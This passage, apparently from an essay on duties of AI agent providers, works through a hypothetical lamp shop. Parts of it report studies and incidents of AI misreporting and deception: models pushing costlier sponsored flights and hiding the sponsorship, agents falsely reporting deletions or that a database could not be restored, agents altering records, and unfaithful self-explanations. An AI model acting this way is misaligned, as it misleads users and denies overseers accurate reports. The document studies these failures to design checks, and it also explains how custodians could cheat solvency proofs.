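Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models handle a conflict between a user and a company. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favor those airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning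 setting and type of user, choosing the sponsors at random to reduce the effect of any bias toward particular brands.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models gave the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

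In another experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and concealed the price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, so a test for lies alone would have passed every model. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than most models in the first experiment but left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time in this one, so a model can apparently give fairly good advice and still disclose badly.

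Newer models may behave differently. Telling a model to serve the customer also doesn't always solve the problem. Many models favored the customer more when told to, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when told to serve only the customer.

Asking for a comparison worked much better. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. The lamp shop's owner can't ask for a table if the agent orders stock at midnight, but the provider could have its software record the alternatives before every purchase. That table would show only prices, so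 the provider would also have to list its commissions.

Maier and colleagues also found that a test can easily overstate disclosure. In an early version of their test, the model that judged the answers was given the tested model's reasoning as well as its reply. It counted the sponsorship as disclosed because the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" appeared in the reasoning, which the user would never have seen. Measured concealment fell to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Providers that test their agents should therefore judge only what the owner sees.

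Greenwood's test of GPT-4o mini adds little on this point. In every scenario, the model passed an automatic check on whether it gave the user a chance to confirm or correct a transaction. But the few scenarios with supplier payments checked whether the money had influenced the model's choice, which is little evidence of whether it would have disclosed the payment to the user.

Sometimes the agent itself doesn't receive the information it should pass on. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for paid advertisements in the results that tools return through the Model Context Protocol. It found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%, but could not examine servers that require a login. The servers it queried returned 6,499 ads, of which 9.3% had an explicit label. For 42.2% of the ads, the study found no label, advertiser's name, reason for showing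 the ad, disclosure of the commercial relationship, or separation from ordinary results.

Where the researchers could tell who had placed an ad, it was nearly always the tool's operator. The shop's provider may therefore not know that a supplier paid to appear at the top of a list. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label for each paid item in a tool's results. The user's software would display the label whatever the model writes. This is a better safeguard than training alone because the disclosure wouldn't depend on the model repeating it.

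### False reports of an agent's own work

Owners also rely on agents to report whether they have finished a task. Cheong and colleagues describe a case that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026. An agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, and later told another user that the record was gone. It had removed the names from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Cheong and colleagues do not consider this deliberate deception, because the agent did not distinguish between the file and the session.

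The lamp shop could easily have the same problem. If a customer asks the shop to erase an address, the agent may delete it from the customer list and report success while copies remain in a backup, in the agent's notes and in an email to a carrier. A better report would name each place the agent checked and each place it could not reach.

Agents are also poor at predicting what their work will cost. Bai and colleagues (2026), whom Cheong and colleagues cite, asked leading models to predict how much text they would process in coding tasks, and the models systematically underestimated it. An owner who pays by usage should therefore rely on a spending cap rather than the agent's estimate.

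There is less evidence on false reports than on sponsorship. The deletion case and the Replit agent's false statement that its customer could not restore a database are single incidents, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work. But researchers have also found agents altering records, so an owner needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the card issuer's list of payments, the email company's record of sent messages, the cloud host's record of commands, or logs designed to reveal tampering.

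### Why a model's explanation is not testimony

When something goes wrong, the owner will ask the agent why it acted as it did. A human bookkeeper who answers this question in court describes what they saw and remember. They may misremember or invent reasons too, but the other side can cross-examine them, and they risk punishment if they lie.

When a language model explains an earlier action, it generates new text from its training and the current conversation. It doesn't have reliable access to the calculations that produced the action, and if the session has ended, it may be working only from a log. Asking again may produce a different explanation, and the threat of a perjury charge doesn't deter software from giving a false one.

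A model's explanation of its answer can be wrong even when the model writes it while solving the problem. Cheong and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples where the correct option was always in the same position. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but the models gave other plausible reasons and never mentioned it. Similarly, an agent might choose Harlan because Harlan came first in the search results, then say it did so because Harlan had the best reviews.

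The agent's explanation can still help an investigator. If the agent reports that it found a token in a certain file, the investigator can open the file and check. The provider's incident notice should describe the events recorded in the logs and quote the agent's explanation separately, as a claim to be checked.

Cheong and colleagues conclude from such findings that AI agents can't reliably fulfill a legal agent's duty of disclosure. That seems right about the software, but most of what the lamp shop needs to know doesn't depend on whether a model can explain its own choices. The provider can read its commission agreements, look up the token's permissions and check the wallet's balance. It can therefore meet most of the duty even if nobody learns why the model chose one supplier over another.

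### Reporting without burying the owner

An agent may take hundreds of actions a day, too many for an owner to read a notice about each one. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. They therefore want a duty of loyalty as well. This is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but a provider can also disclose much less at a time. Section 8.11 covers facts the principal would wish to have, and few shop owners would wish to have a notice about every email the agent opens.

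The provider can reserve immediate notices for exceptions. For the lamp shop, these would include any loss, a payment to an unapproved supplier, a new company gaining access to the files, or a new commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission on a schedule that depends on severity, and the timing of notices to owners could depend on severity too. Ordinary software should apply these rules, because a model that has made a mistake may fail to detect it.

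The owner might set a threshold for reporting routine payments, such as a same-day message about any payment above $200, and leave smaller ones for the monthly statement. But forty wrong charges of $5 also add up to $200, so the software should apply the threshold to each recipient's monthly total as well as to single payments. It should report conflicts of interest whatever the amount, since a commission of a few dollars per order can influence every order.

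The owner should be able to see the complete ledger and execution trace on request. An owner who doesn't want to hear about commissions on cheap office supplies can say so, because § 8.06 lets a principal decline to know. The provider should ask about this in a separate question when the owner signs up, because a sentence deep in the terms of service is poor evidence that the owner didn't want to be told.

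## Giving assets back and ending access

Suppose the lamp shop's owner hires a bookkeeper and no longer wants the agent. The owner now wants back everything the monthly custody statement lists as within the agent's reach. A bailee has to return goods when the owner validly asks for them or when the purpose of the bailment ends, and a provider can take on the same duty by contract. But most of what the shop handed over is data or access, which can't be physically returned.

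### Refusing to return an asset

A holder that refuses to return goods may be liable for conversion. 3PB's *Three Months On* (2026), a barristers' review of the new English law on digital property, defines conversion as interference that is inconsistent with another person's right to immediate possession. A customer may lack this right during a repair but gains it when the work ends, so a holder that kept the goods lawfully until then can convert them by doing nothing. The law normally excuses a short delay to check who is asking for the goods.

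After *Yuen*, an English owner can't bring this claim over bitcoin. An Australian case is closer to the lamp shop's position because it concerns someone entrusted with an asset. Jeff Conrad paid Adam Poulton $10,000 to invest in bitcoin for him, according to Bits of Blocks' *It's the vibe*. In September 2025 the Supreme Court of Tasmania treated exclusive control through a private key as possession, though *It's the vibe* describes these remarks as not essential to the decision. The issues on appeal include whether bitcoin is subject to conversion and to detinue, an older claim against a holder who wrongly keeps goods, according to the High Court of Australia's *Poulton v. Conrad* (2026) page. The court's *Short Particulars of Cases* (2026) lists the hearing for August 13, 2026.

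Sheehan (2026), in *Theft and 'Quasi-Conversion' of Crypto-Assets*, hopes the court will reject conversion, and would instead let owners sue anyone who interferes with their use of the coins and has some knowledge of doing so. An owner who had sent the provider a written demand could easily prove that knowledge. Until courts settle the matter, the shop is safer with a contract that requires the provider to return everything within a fixed time and in a usable format.

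### Liens for unpaid work

The law lets some holders delay returning an asset. A mechanic who has repaired a car can keep it until the customer pays for the work. This right, called a possessory lien, doesn't ordinarily allow the mechanic to use or sell the car.

English law doesn't extend this right, known as a lien, to data. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that in *Your Response v Datateam*, a database manager's contract with a publisher didn't say how the subscriber list would be returned, so when the contract ended, each side wanted the other to perform first. A district judge thought a lien could cover electronic records much like paper ones. Lord Justice Moore-Bick sympathized, but held that controlling a database is not the same as possessing it. Pinsent Masons reports that the manager had also breached its contract by refusing to give the publisher a copy.

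An English provider that is owed $20 therefore can't claim a lien on the shop's order history, although its contract may let it suspend the service. This seems fair, because losing its records or website may force a shop to close, while a customer can manage for a week without a coat. A provider may have better reasons than an unpaid bill to delay returning money, such as a court order that freezes it or a rival claim to it.

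### What return means for each asset

Money is the easiest asset to return. The provider sends the shop's $280 in digital dollars to an address whose key only the owner has, and anyone can see on the public blockchain that the old address is empty. The provider should also search its records for other addresses that the agent created. The payment card holds no money, so the owner cancels it with the card issuer once pending payments have cleared.

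The service that issued a scoped token has to revoke it, because if the agent only deletes its own copy, any other copy still works. Revocation also depends on the receiving services checking whether a token has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that revoking a token is extremely hard, or even impossible, if the receiving service checks it entirely offline. One remedy is to issue tokens that last about five minutes and have the agent keep renewing them. An agent whose access has been revoked can't renew its token, but the frequent renewals slow the agent's work.

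A provider still knows a password after returning it, so the owner has to set a new one, sign out every open session, and check that nobody has changed the account's recovery address. Replacing a private key takes more work. The key to an ordinary wallet address can't be changed, so the owner has to create a new wallet and move the coins there. The owner also has to give customers the new address, because the provider can still spend anything they send to the old one.

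The provider should return files in a format that other software can open, then delete its copies. Along with the cloud server, it should hand over the domain records, scheduled jobs, bills and list of users. *Credentials Residue* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a meeting-summary tool that a company had retired six months earlier. The tool's access to the company's Google Workspace, a service account and a test set full of customer transcripts were still in place, "all still billing".

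### Work that continues after access ends

Revoking a token may not stop work that the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which someone cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. But another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote program can still act on it. The table, adapted from the paper, lists what each signal shows.

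| What the owner sees | What it shows | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirms cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | Subtasks and prepared payments go ahead |
| The program has exited | That one program stopped | Timers, queued jobs and remote tasks continue |
| The token no longer works | The service now rejects that token | Tokens derived from it still work, and services finish jobs they had accepted |

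Zhu and Wang ran a small test of their own remedy. A scheduled action still went through when they only canceled the task, and also when they only withdrew the authority at its source. It failed when the service that would carry out the action also blocked anything under the old authority. The lamp shop's owner should therefore cancel a standing lampshade order with the supplier as well as with the agent. Zhu and Wang treat missing evidence as "indeterminate" and never count a timeout as success. A provider that gets no reply from a service should tell the owner that it doesn't know whether the work has stopped.

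### Why nobody can prove deletion

Deleting every copy of a file is difficult partly because the agent makes new copies as it works. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat history. Gemini let the user delete individual prompts, but its replies still contained the information.

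*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) traces how such copies spread. For example, a user tells an assistant a new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. Deleting the original message leaves the summary, the note and the profile entry in place, along with any copies in the search index and last night's backup. The researchers also read the code of mem0, a popular memory tool, and found that its delete function writes the old text into a history table.

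They then tested what an attacker who had every stored file and the system's current keys could recover. Ordinary deletion left 70 of 71 "forgotten" secrets readable. Encrypting each memory under its own key and destroying the deleted message's key still left 67 readable, because the agent's summaries had different keys. In the researchers' own system, each summary's key depends on the keys to everything the model saw when writing it, so destroying the message's key also makes the summary unreadable, even in backups. The attacker recovered nothing from this system.

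That system can also erase data the owner wanted to keep. When the agent summarized whole sessions, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the memories derived from them, compared with 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. This loss doesn't matter when a customer leaves, because all the data must be deleted. A provider could encrypt all of the lamp shop's data under one master key and destroy that key when the shop leaves. Copies that had already left the system, such as emails to a carrier, would still be readable.

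Asking an agent whether it remembers something is a poor way to check that the information is gone. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each one. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, the assistants answered fewer questions about it. But when the same models were given the remaining related records directly, they worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a model still left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. The researchers built these clues into the conversations, so real ones may reveal less.

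Even a perfect search could not prove that no copy remains, because anyone can copy ordinary data any number of times, as *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) explains. *Proving Erasure* (2019) points out that copying also leaves no trace in the original, so a server can't prove that it kept no secret backup. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) notes a limited exception for devices with a known amount of memory. An owner could fill such a device with random data and check that it holds all of it, which leaves no room for the old file. This doesn't work with a cloud company, which can always add another disk. Quantum states are harder to copy, but ordinary files such as invoices aren't stored in them.

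The owner can still get a written statement from the provider, which would be liable if the statement were false. It should give the date when the last backup expires and cover the places where *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that traces survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. Some records should outlast the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a "retired" status, separate from deletion, so that ending an agent's access doesn't erase the evidence of what it did. The statement should therefore also list the records the provider is keeping, with the reason and end date for each.

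### Events that end an agent's authority

Sometimes an agent should stop even though nobody has told it to. The American Law Institute's Restatement lists the events that end a legal agent's authority in §§ 3.06 to 3.10. These rules apply directly only if the provider is the shop's legal agent, but they are a useful checklist for any agent that runs unattended.

| Event | When authority ends | What the AI agent should do |
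|---|---|---|
| The owner revokes it | When the legal agent has notice, whatever the contract says | Stop, and report unfinished work |
| The task or agreed term ends | As the parties agreed | Give up access for that task |
| The owner would clearly no longer agree | When the legal agent should reasonably conclude this | Pause and ask |
| The owner dies | When the legal agent has notice | Freeze the assets and alert the provider's staff |
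| The owner loses capacity | When the legal agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it | Freeze the assets, unless a written instrument continues the authority |
| The owner's company ceases to exist or starts a process that will end it | At that point, except as the law provides | Freeze the assets and wait for whoever is now in charge |
| The provider ceases to exist or starts such a process | At that point, except as the law provides | Stop new work and return the assets |
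| The provider withdraws | When the owner has notice | Hand everything over before its access ends |

If the lamp shop is a company, the owner's death doesn't end the agent's authority, because the company is the principal. If the owner runs the shop as an individual, the provider needs a way to find out that the owner has died. It could ask the owner every 30 days to confirm that the agent should continue. A missed reply would be a good reason to pause purchases, even though it isn't notice of death.

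A relative may also report the owner's death by emailing the shop's mailbox, which the agent reads. Even if the agent can't verify the message, it should pause and alert the provider's staff, because an owner who is still alive can undo a pause. It shouldn't release anything until staff have checked the executor's papers, since a thief could invent a death and pose as the executor.

Ending an agent's authority doesn't automatically end its apparent authority. Under § 3.11, a supplier can still hold the shop to an order if the shop's conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the agent still works for the shop. The owner therefore needs to tell suppliers when the agent's job ends.

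### Access that outlasts the job

Companies often forget to remove an agent's access. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) reports that 52% had a formal process for creating them, and only 19% were highly confident that agents were fully retired when no longer needed. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that 65.4% of deployed agentic chatbots had never done anything since their creation, yet their credentials still worked.

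Both sets of figures come from Token Security, which sells tools for this problem. The company paid for the survey and helped write its questions. The survey also asked about procedures and confidence rather than counting live credentials. But the explanation is plausible, because somebody needs the credential when an agent starts work and nobody notices it once the agent has stopped. The lamp shop has no security team to look for old tokens, so every token should have an expiry date that ends the agent's access even if everyone forgets about it.

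### Prime Trust's lost wallets

A provider may intend to return an asset and find that it can't. Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held cryptocurrency for other businesses, set up several offline wallets in 2018. 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'* describes one, the 98f Wallet, which required a particular handheld device for transfers. Prime Trust had etched the backup phrases, which can recreate a lost key, into pieces of steel.

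Prime Trust later moved its cryptocurrency to Fireblocks, an outside platform, and new managers took over in 2020. The previous managers had reportedly told them that all the assets were accessible on Fireblocks, according to a regulatory filing quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *Prime Trust Placed Into Receivership, Lost $82M of Customer Funds*. According to The Nevada Independent, Prime Trust started giving customers the old wallets' addresses again in January 2021 because it had difficulty creating new ones on Fireblocks. Customers' deposits then went into wallets the company could not open.

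Prime Trust did not discover that it could not open the 98f Wallet until December 2021, when a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It spent about $76.4 million buying ether to meet withdrawals, and Nevada's regulator alleged that it used customers' money to do so. In June 2023 the regulator ordered the company to stop taking deposits. Williams (2023), in *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC*, announced that Prime Trust had failed to safeguard assets and breached its fiduciary duties. The company then filed for bankruptcy, with $38.9 million still in the wallet. In its filing, it also blamed poor control of spending, so the lost wallet was probably not the only cause.

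The coins stayed visible on the blockchain, so comparing customers' balances with the wallet's might have found nothing wrong. Withdrawing a few dollars in January 2021 would have exposed the problem before any customer used the old addresses again. The lamp shop's owner can run similar tests every few months by withdrawing $1 from the wallet, opening a downloaded copy of the records folder, and logging in to the cloud account without the provider's help.

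### Closing down the lamp shop's agent

If the owner and the provider are on good terms, they could close the arrangement in this order:

1. The provider suspends the agent but leaves its records and access in place. If the agent kept working, it could place new orders while everyone else was trying to finish.
2. The provider lists unpaid orders, scheduled jobs, tokens and wallet addresses. It does this before cutting off access because it may need that access to find them.
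3. The provider makes the owner the administrator and billing contact for the cloud account, and returns the files. Once its own access has gone, it may be unable to make these changes.
4. The owner opens the files, restores the order history on another machine and logs in alone. If anything fails, the provider still has a copy and can try again.
5. The owner creates a new wallet. The provider sends $1, the owner checks that the new wallet can spend it, and the provider sends the rest. The owner settles or cancels outstanding orders and then cancels the card, so that no supplier's payment bounces.
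6. The owner revokes the agent's access to the mailbox, then revokes the other tokens and changes any shared passwords. The mailbox comes first because an agent that can read the mail can read password-reset links for the other accounts.
7. The owner tells suppliers that the agent no longer acts for the shop, and gives customers the new wallet address.
8. The provider gives the owner the ledger and execution trace, deletes its remaining copies, and signs the deletion statement. Deletion comes this late because the earlier steps may reveal a missing file or an unexplained payment.
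9. A month later, the owner checks the card statement, the cloud bill and the old wallet address for anything that kept running.

A shop owner who suspects theft should first cut off the agent's access and cancel the card. This may make some files harder to recover and leave a supplier unpaid for a few days, but the owner can usually fix those problems more easily than recover stolen money.

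## Checking that the assets are still there

If the lamp shop's owner discovers a missing file or an empty wallet only when closing the account, it may be too late to recover anything. The owner needs to check sooner but can't open all 1,214 files every evening. The easiest check is to ask somebody other than the provider. If nobody else can answer, the owner can test a small sample and still learn a good deal about the whole.

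### Confirmation from an outside party

An auditor checks whether a company has the cash it reports by asking the company's bank. This works only if the answer really comes from the bank, as the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard showed in 2020.

Wirecard reported large revenues from partner companies that supposedly processed card payments for it in Asia. According to its books, much of the money went into escrow accounts run by an outside trustee. After the *Financial Times* questioned this business, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG (2020) had only the trustee's confirmations, and no bank statements, as evidence for about €1 billion in payments into these accounts from 2016 to 2018. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard and stopped answering the company's inquiries. The partners had also paid €85 million into accounts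 at Wirecard's own bank, and KPMG could match those payments to statements.

KPMG saw letters in which two banks confirmed balances for the end of 2019. It also wanted confirmation directly from the departments at those banks that handle such inquiries, but the pandemic delayed this, so KPMG would not vouch for the letters.

On June 18, 2020, Wirecard disclosed that its auditor, EY, lacked sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trustee accounts, about a quarter of the balance sheet, and that there were signs of "spurious balance confirmations" (*Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed*, 2020). The money was supposedly in two Philippine banks, but the country's central bank governor said that both denied having Wirecard as a client and that no money seemed to have entered the country (DW, *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*). On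 June 22, Wirecard conceded that the balances probably did not exist (*Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company*, 2020).

EY blamed an elaborate fraud and argued that even the most robust audit might not have uncovered it (Fortune, 2020). This is partly fair, since the deception apparently involved people at several institutions. But the Singapore bank OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account there. Asking the bank directly might have exposed the problem much earlier.

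In September 2026 the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that it was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

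A monthly statement from the lamp shop's provider, or a PDF that the agent forwards, is no better evidence than the Wirecard trustee's confirmations. The owner should open the card issuer's own app, log in to the cloud host's website and look up the wallet's address on the public blockchain. An owner who needs to contact one of these companies should get its contact details from somewhere other than the provider, and should avoid email because the agent reads the shop's mailbox and can send mail from it.

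These checks take a few minutes a month. They don't help when the provider holds the assets itself, for example by storing the shop's files on its own servers or pooling its customers' money in one wallet. The owner then needs evidence that the provider can't easily fake.

### Sampling a stored file

Suppose the shop gives its provider a large archive of product photographs and videos. The provider might delete videos that nobody opens to resell the space, or lose some by accident and hide the loss to protect its reputation. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe both motives in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*.

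Asking the provider for a hash of the archive every month, to compare with one the owner kept, would be a poor test of whether the archive is still there. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. But the provider could calculate the hash once, save it, delete the archive and still pass the test every month.

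The owner therefore has to ask a new, unpredictable question each time. In the simplest version, the owner's software divides the archive into 10,000 equal blocks, keeps a hash of each, and asks for a few hundred random blocks every month, so the provider can pass reliably only by keeping nearly all of them.

How many blocks are enough? If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, a random pick lands on a block that is still there with probability 1 − f. If the software checks c blocks, all of them are still there with probability (1 − f)^c. The chance of detecting the loss is therefore

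P = 1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of the archive is missing and the software checks 460 blocks, it detects the loss about 99% of the time, because the probability of overlooking it is 0.99^460. For this level of confidence, 460 blocks are enough whether the archive has 10,000 blocks or 10 billion. Larger losses are easier to find, so if a tenth of the archive is missing, checking 44 blocks gives the same confidence.

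This version still requires the owner to store 10,000 hashes and download 460 blocks a month. In 2007 Ateniese and several of the same colleagues introduced provable data possession, which removes most of this storage and downloading. Before uploading the archive, the owner's software uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each block and stores the tags with the provider, alongside the archive. The owner needs to keep only the keys.

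Anyone can combine the tags of several blocks into a valid tag for the sum of those blocks. When the owner's software names 460 blocks, the provider combines them into one short proof, combines their tags in the same way, and returns both. The software uses the key to check that the two match. A provider that has lost one of the chosen blocks can't calculate the right combination, and it can't forge a tag without the key.

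In Ateniese and colleagues' scheme, the challenge and the response are each about 130 bytes, however large the file is. Their software checked a 64-megabyte file in about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without it. The owner can repeat the check any number of times, and one variant lets an outsider, such as the shop's accountant, run it.

The owner should keep the key away from the agent, because an agent that can rewrite a file and make a new tag for it can hide its own mistakes. The check shows only that the archive has not changed since the owner tagged it, so a copy that was already damaged when tagged will still pass. An order database changes all day, so the owner should tag dated backups of it that nobody edits.

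The shop doesn't need any of this for its folder of 1,214 records. A small program can download all of them overnight and compare their hashes with a list kept on the owner's computer. Sampling is worthwhile for archives too large to download.

### Small losses

Sampling is bad at finding small losses. If the provider has lost one block of 10,000, a check of 460 random blocks finds the loss 4.6% of the time. Twelve monthly checks, each with a new random sample, would find it about 43% of the time. Even a loss this small can be serious, because a single changed bit may ruin an encrypted file.

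The remedy is to store extra data from which software can rebuild what is missing. Suppose the owner wants to keep the numbers 7 and 5 and also stores their sum, 12. If any one of the three numbers disappears, software can calculate it from the other two. Erasure codes apply the same idea to blocks of a file. One such code adds 12 check blocks to every 128 original blocks, and any 128 of the resulting 140 are enough to rebuild the rest.

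A provider would then have to lose at least 13 blocks from the same group to damage the file. The owner's software uses secret keys to hide which blocks belong together, so a dishonest provider can't target one group. It would have to delete many blocks at random, which sampling is good at detecting. Ateniese and colleagues simulated this code with 1,137 checked blocks and found that the chance of damaging the file without detection was below 1 in 100,000, however many blocks the provider deleted. The extra blocks increase storage by about 9%.

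Proofs of retrievability, which Juels and Kaliski also proposed in 2007, use such codes to give the owner confidence that the entire file can be recovered. Ateniese and colleagues say that this scheme shuffles and encrypts the whole encoded file, which takes a long time and slows ordinary reading. They prefer to leave the original file in order and shuffle and encrypt only the check blocks.

Neither method proves that the provider will return the archive or that nobody else has a copy. The provider could answer every challenge and then refuse to hand anything over. If the provider stops answering, the owner should treat the archive as lost and start restoring it from another copy.

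### A tree of hashes and sums

When a provider pools its customers' money, they also need to check how much it owes them in total. Anyone can see on the blockchain that the provider's wallet holds $880, but not whether the provider owes its customers $880 or $8,800. FTX's customers had no way to compare what the exchange held with what it owed. Customers need to be able to verify the total owed without seeing each other's accounts.

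*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes one solution, by Maxwell and Todd, that uses a special kind of Merkle tree. In an ordinary Merkle tree, software hashes pieces of data, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any piece of data changes the root. In Maxwell and Todd's version, every node also carries a sum of money.

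Suppose the provider owes the lamp shop $280, the bakery $350 and the florist $250, and the tree has an empty fourth place with a balance of zero. A safe version works like this:

1. For each customer, the provider creates a node with the customer's balance and a hash of the customer's name, balance and a random number. The random number prevents others from guessing what is behind the hash.
2. It joins the lamp shop and the bakery under a node with the sum $630, and the florist and the empty place under a node with $250. Each new node's hash covers the hashes and the sums of both nodes below it.
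3. It joins these two nodes to form the root, with the sum $880, and publishes the root where all customers can see it.
4. It gives the lamp shop the shop's own random number, the bakery's node and the $250 node. The shop's software adds $280, $350 and $250, recalculates the hashes, and checks that it gets the published root.

Each extra layer doubles the number of customers the tree can hold but adds only one node to each customer's check. Twenty layers are enough for 1,048,576 customers, so each of a million customers needs only about 20 nodes from the provider. The provider has to make the root public because otherwise it could show each customer a different tree.

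A small design error can defeat the whole check. *Proof of Liabilities*, an early program for building such trees, calculated each node's hash from its total and the two hashes below it, but not the two separate sums. A dishonest provider could exploit this by giving the node above the lamp shop and the bakery a sum of $350 instead of $630. It would tell the lamp shop that the bakery's balance is $70, and the bakery that the lamp shop's is zero. Both customers would get $350 and the same hash, so neither would notice the missing $280. If the hash covers both sums separately, the two customers get different hashes and at least one sees that something is wrong.

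*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that several high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs of solvency incorrectly.

The provider could also cheat by filling the empty place with an invented customer whose balance is −$250. This would cancel out the florist's money and lower the root from $880 to $630. The florist would see a suspicious −$250 next to its own balance, but the lamp shop and the bakery would see only a harmless-looking total of zero for the two accounts on the other side. If nobody rejected negative balances, one invented customer could cancel out the money of everyone in the tree.

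Customers' software should therefore reject any negative sum. That is not enough if the florist never checks, or if the tree hides the amounts. Some newer designs hide them because in the simple tree the lamp shop learns the bakery's balance. They replace each amount with a commitment, a value that conceals the amount but that software can still add to other commitments. Nobody can tell whether a concealed amount is negative, so the provider has to attach a range proof, which shows that each balance is between zero and some maximum without revealing the balance.

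### Customers who never check

A customer who checks the tree learns that their own balance is in the total, but can't tell whether the provider left somebody else out. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) points out that a custodian can exclude accounts and still produce a mathematically valid proof.

Only the customers who were left out can detect the omission. If each customer checks with probability q, independently of the others, and the provider leaves out k of them, nobody notices with probability (1 − q)^k. If 1% of customers check and the provider leaves out 500, that probability is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. An exchange with millions of customers would gain little from hiding 500 ordinary accounts, so checks by a small share of customers seem to protect everyone.

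Small providers are more likely to go undetected when they leave customers out. If a provider has 200 customers and each has a 1% chance of checking, it could leave out all 200 and still have a 13% chance of not being caught. At the lamp shop's provider, a much larger share of customers would have to check to catch omissions reliably.

The formula also assumes that the provider can't tell who will check and that one complaint is enough to expose it. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, 1% of customers check overall, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the exchange can identify customers who won't. The table shows how many customers an exchange could leave out with a 90% chance of avoiding exposure.

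| Exchange's ability to predict | One complaint exposes it | Ten complaints needed | Fifty complaints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 624 | 4,122 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 6,223 | 41,183 |
| 0.99 | 1,054 | 62,214 | 411,795 |

Jump Crypto does not claim that the most extreme figures are realistic. But an exchange can easily predict which customers will check, because they usually begin the check on its own website. If it takes a day to respond, it could even put an omitted customer back into the tree before sending the proof. It can also easily dismiss complaints, since many come from customers who have forgotten a recent trade.

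A provider can prevent much of this by publishing the root on a fixed date and automatically sending every customer a proof. The lamp shop's software could then compare the stated balance with its payment records and alert the shop only if they differ. If most customers ran such software, the provider would gain little from predicting who would check. Jump Crypto also suggests having auditors pose as ordinary customers.

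A customer can help the provider cheat, and more checking doesn't solve this problem. Mohamed and Karame describe a customer who lets the exchange report their balance as zero in return for priority in withdrawals. The customer risks very little, because if they start to doubt the exchange, they can still run the check and complain as though they were a victim. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring the customer's digital signature on every change to their balance. The customer could still agree to a false zero, but they would have to sign for it and could not later deny having agreed.

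### What a signature proves about reserves

The tree records what the provider owes. To show what it has, the provider can publish its wallet's address and sign a message with the wallet's private key. Anyone can verify the signature, and only somebody with the key could have made it. The message should include something new, such as a random phrase from the customers, so that the provider can't reuse an old signature.

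This check would have exposed Prime Trust's lost wallet, because the company couldn't have signed a message with a key it no longer had.

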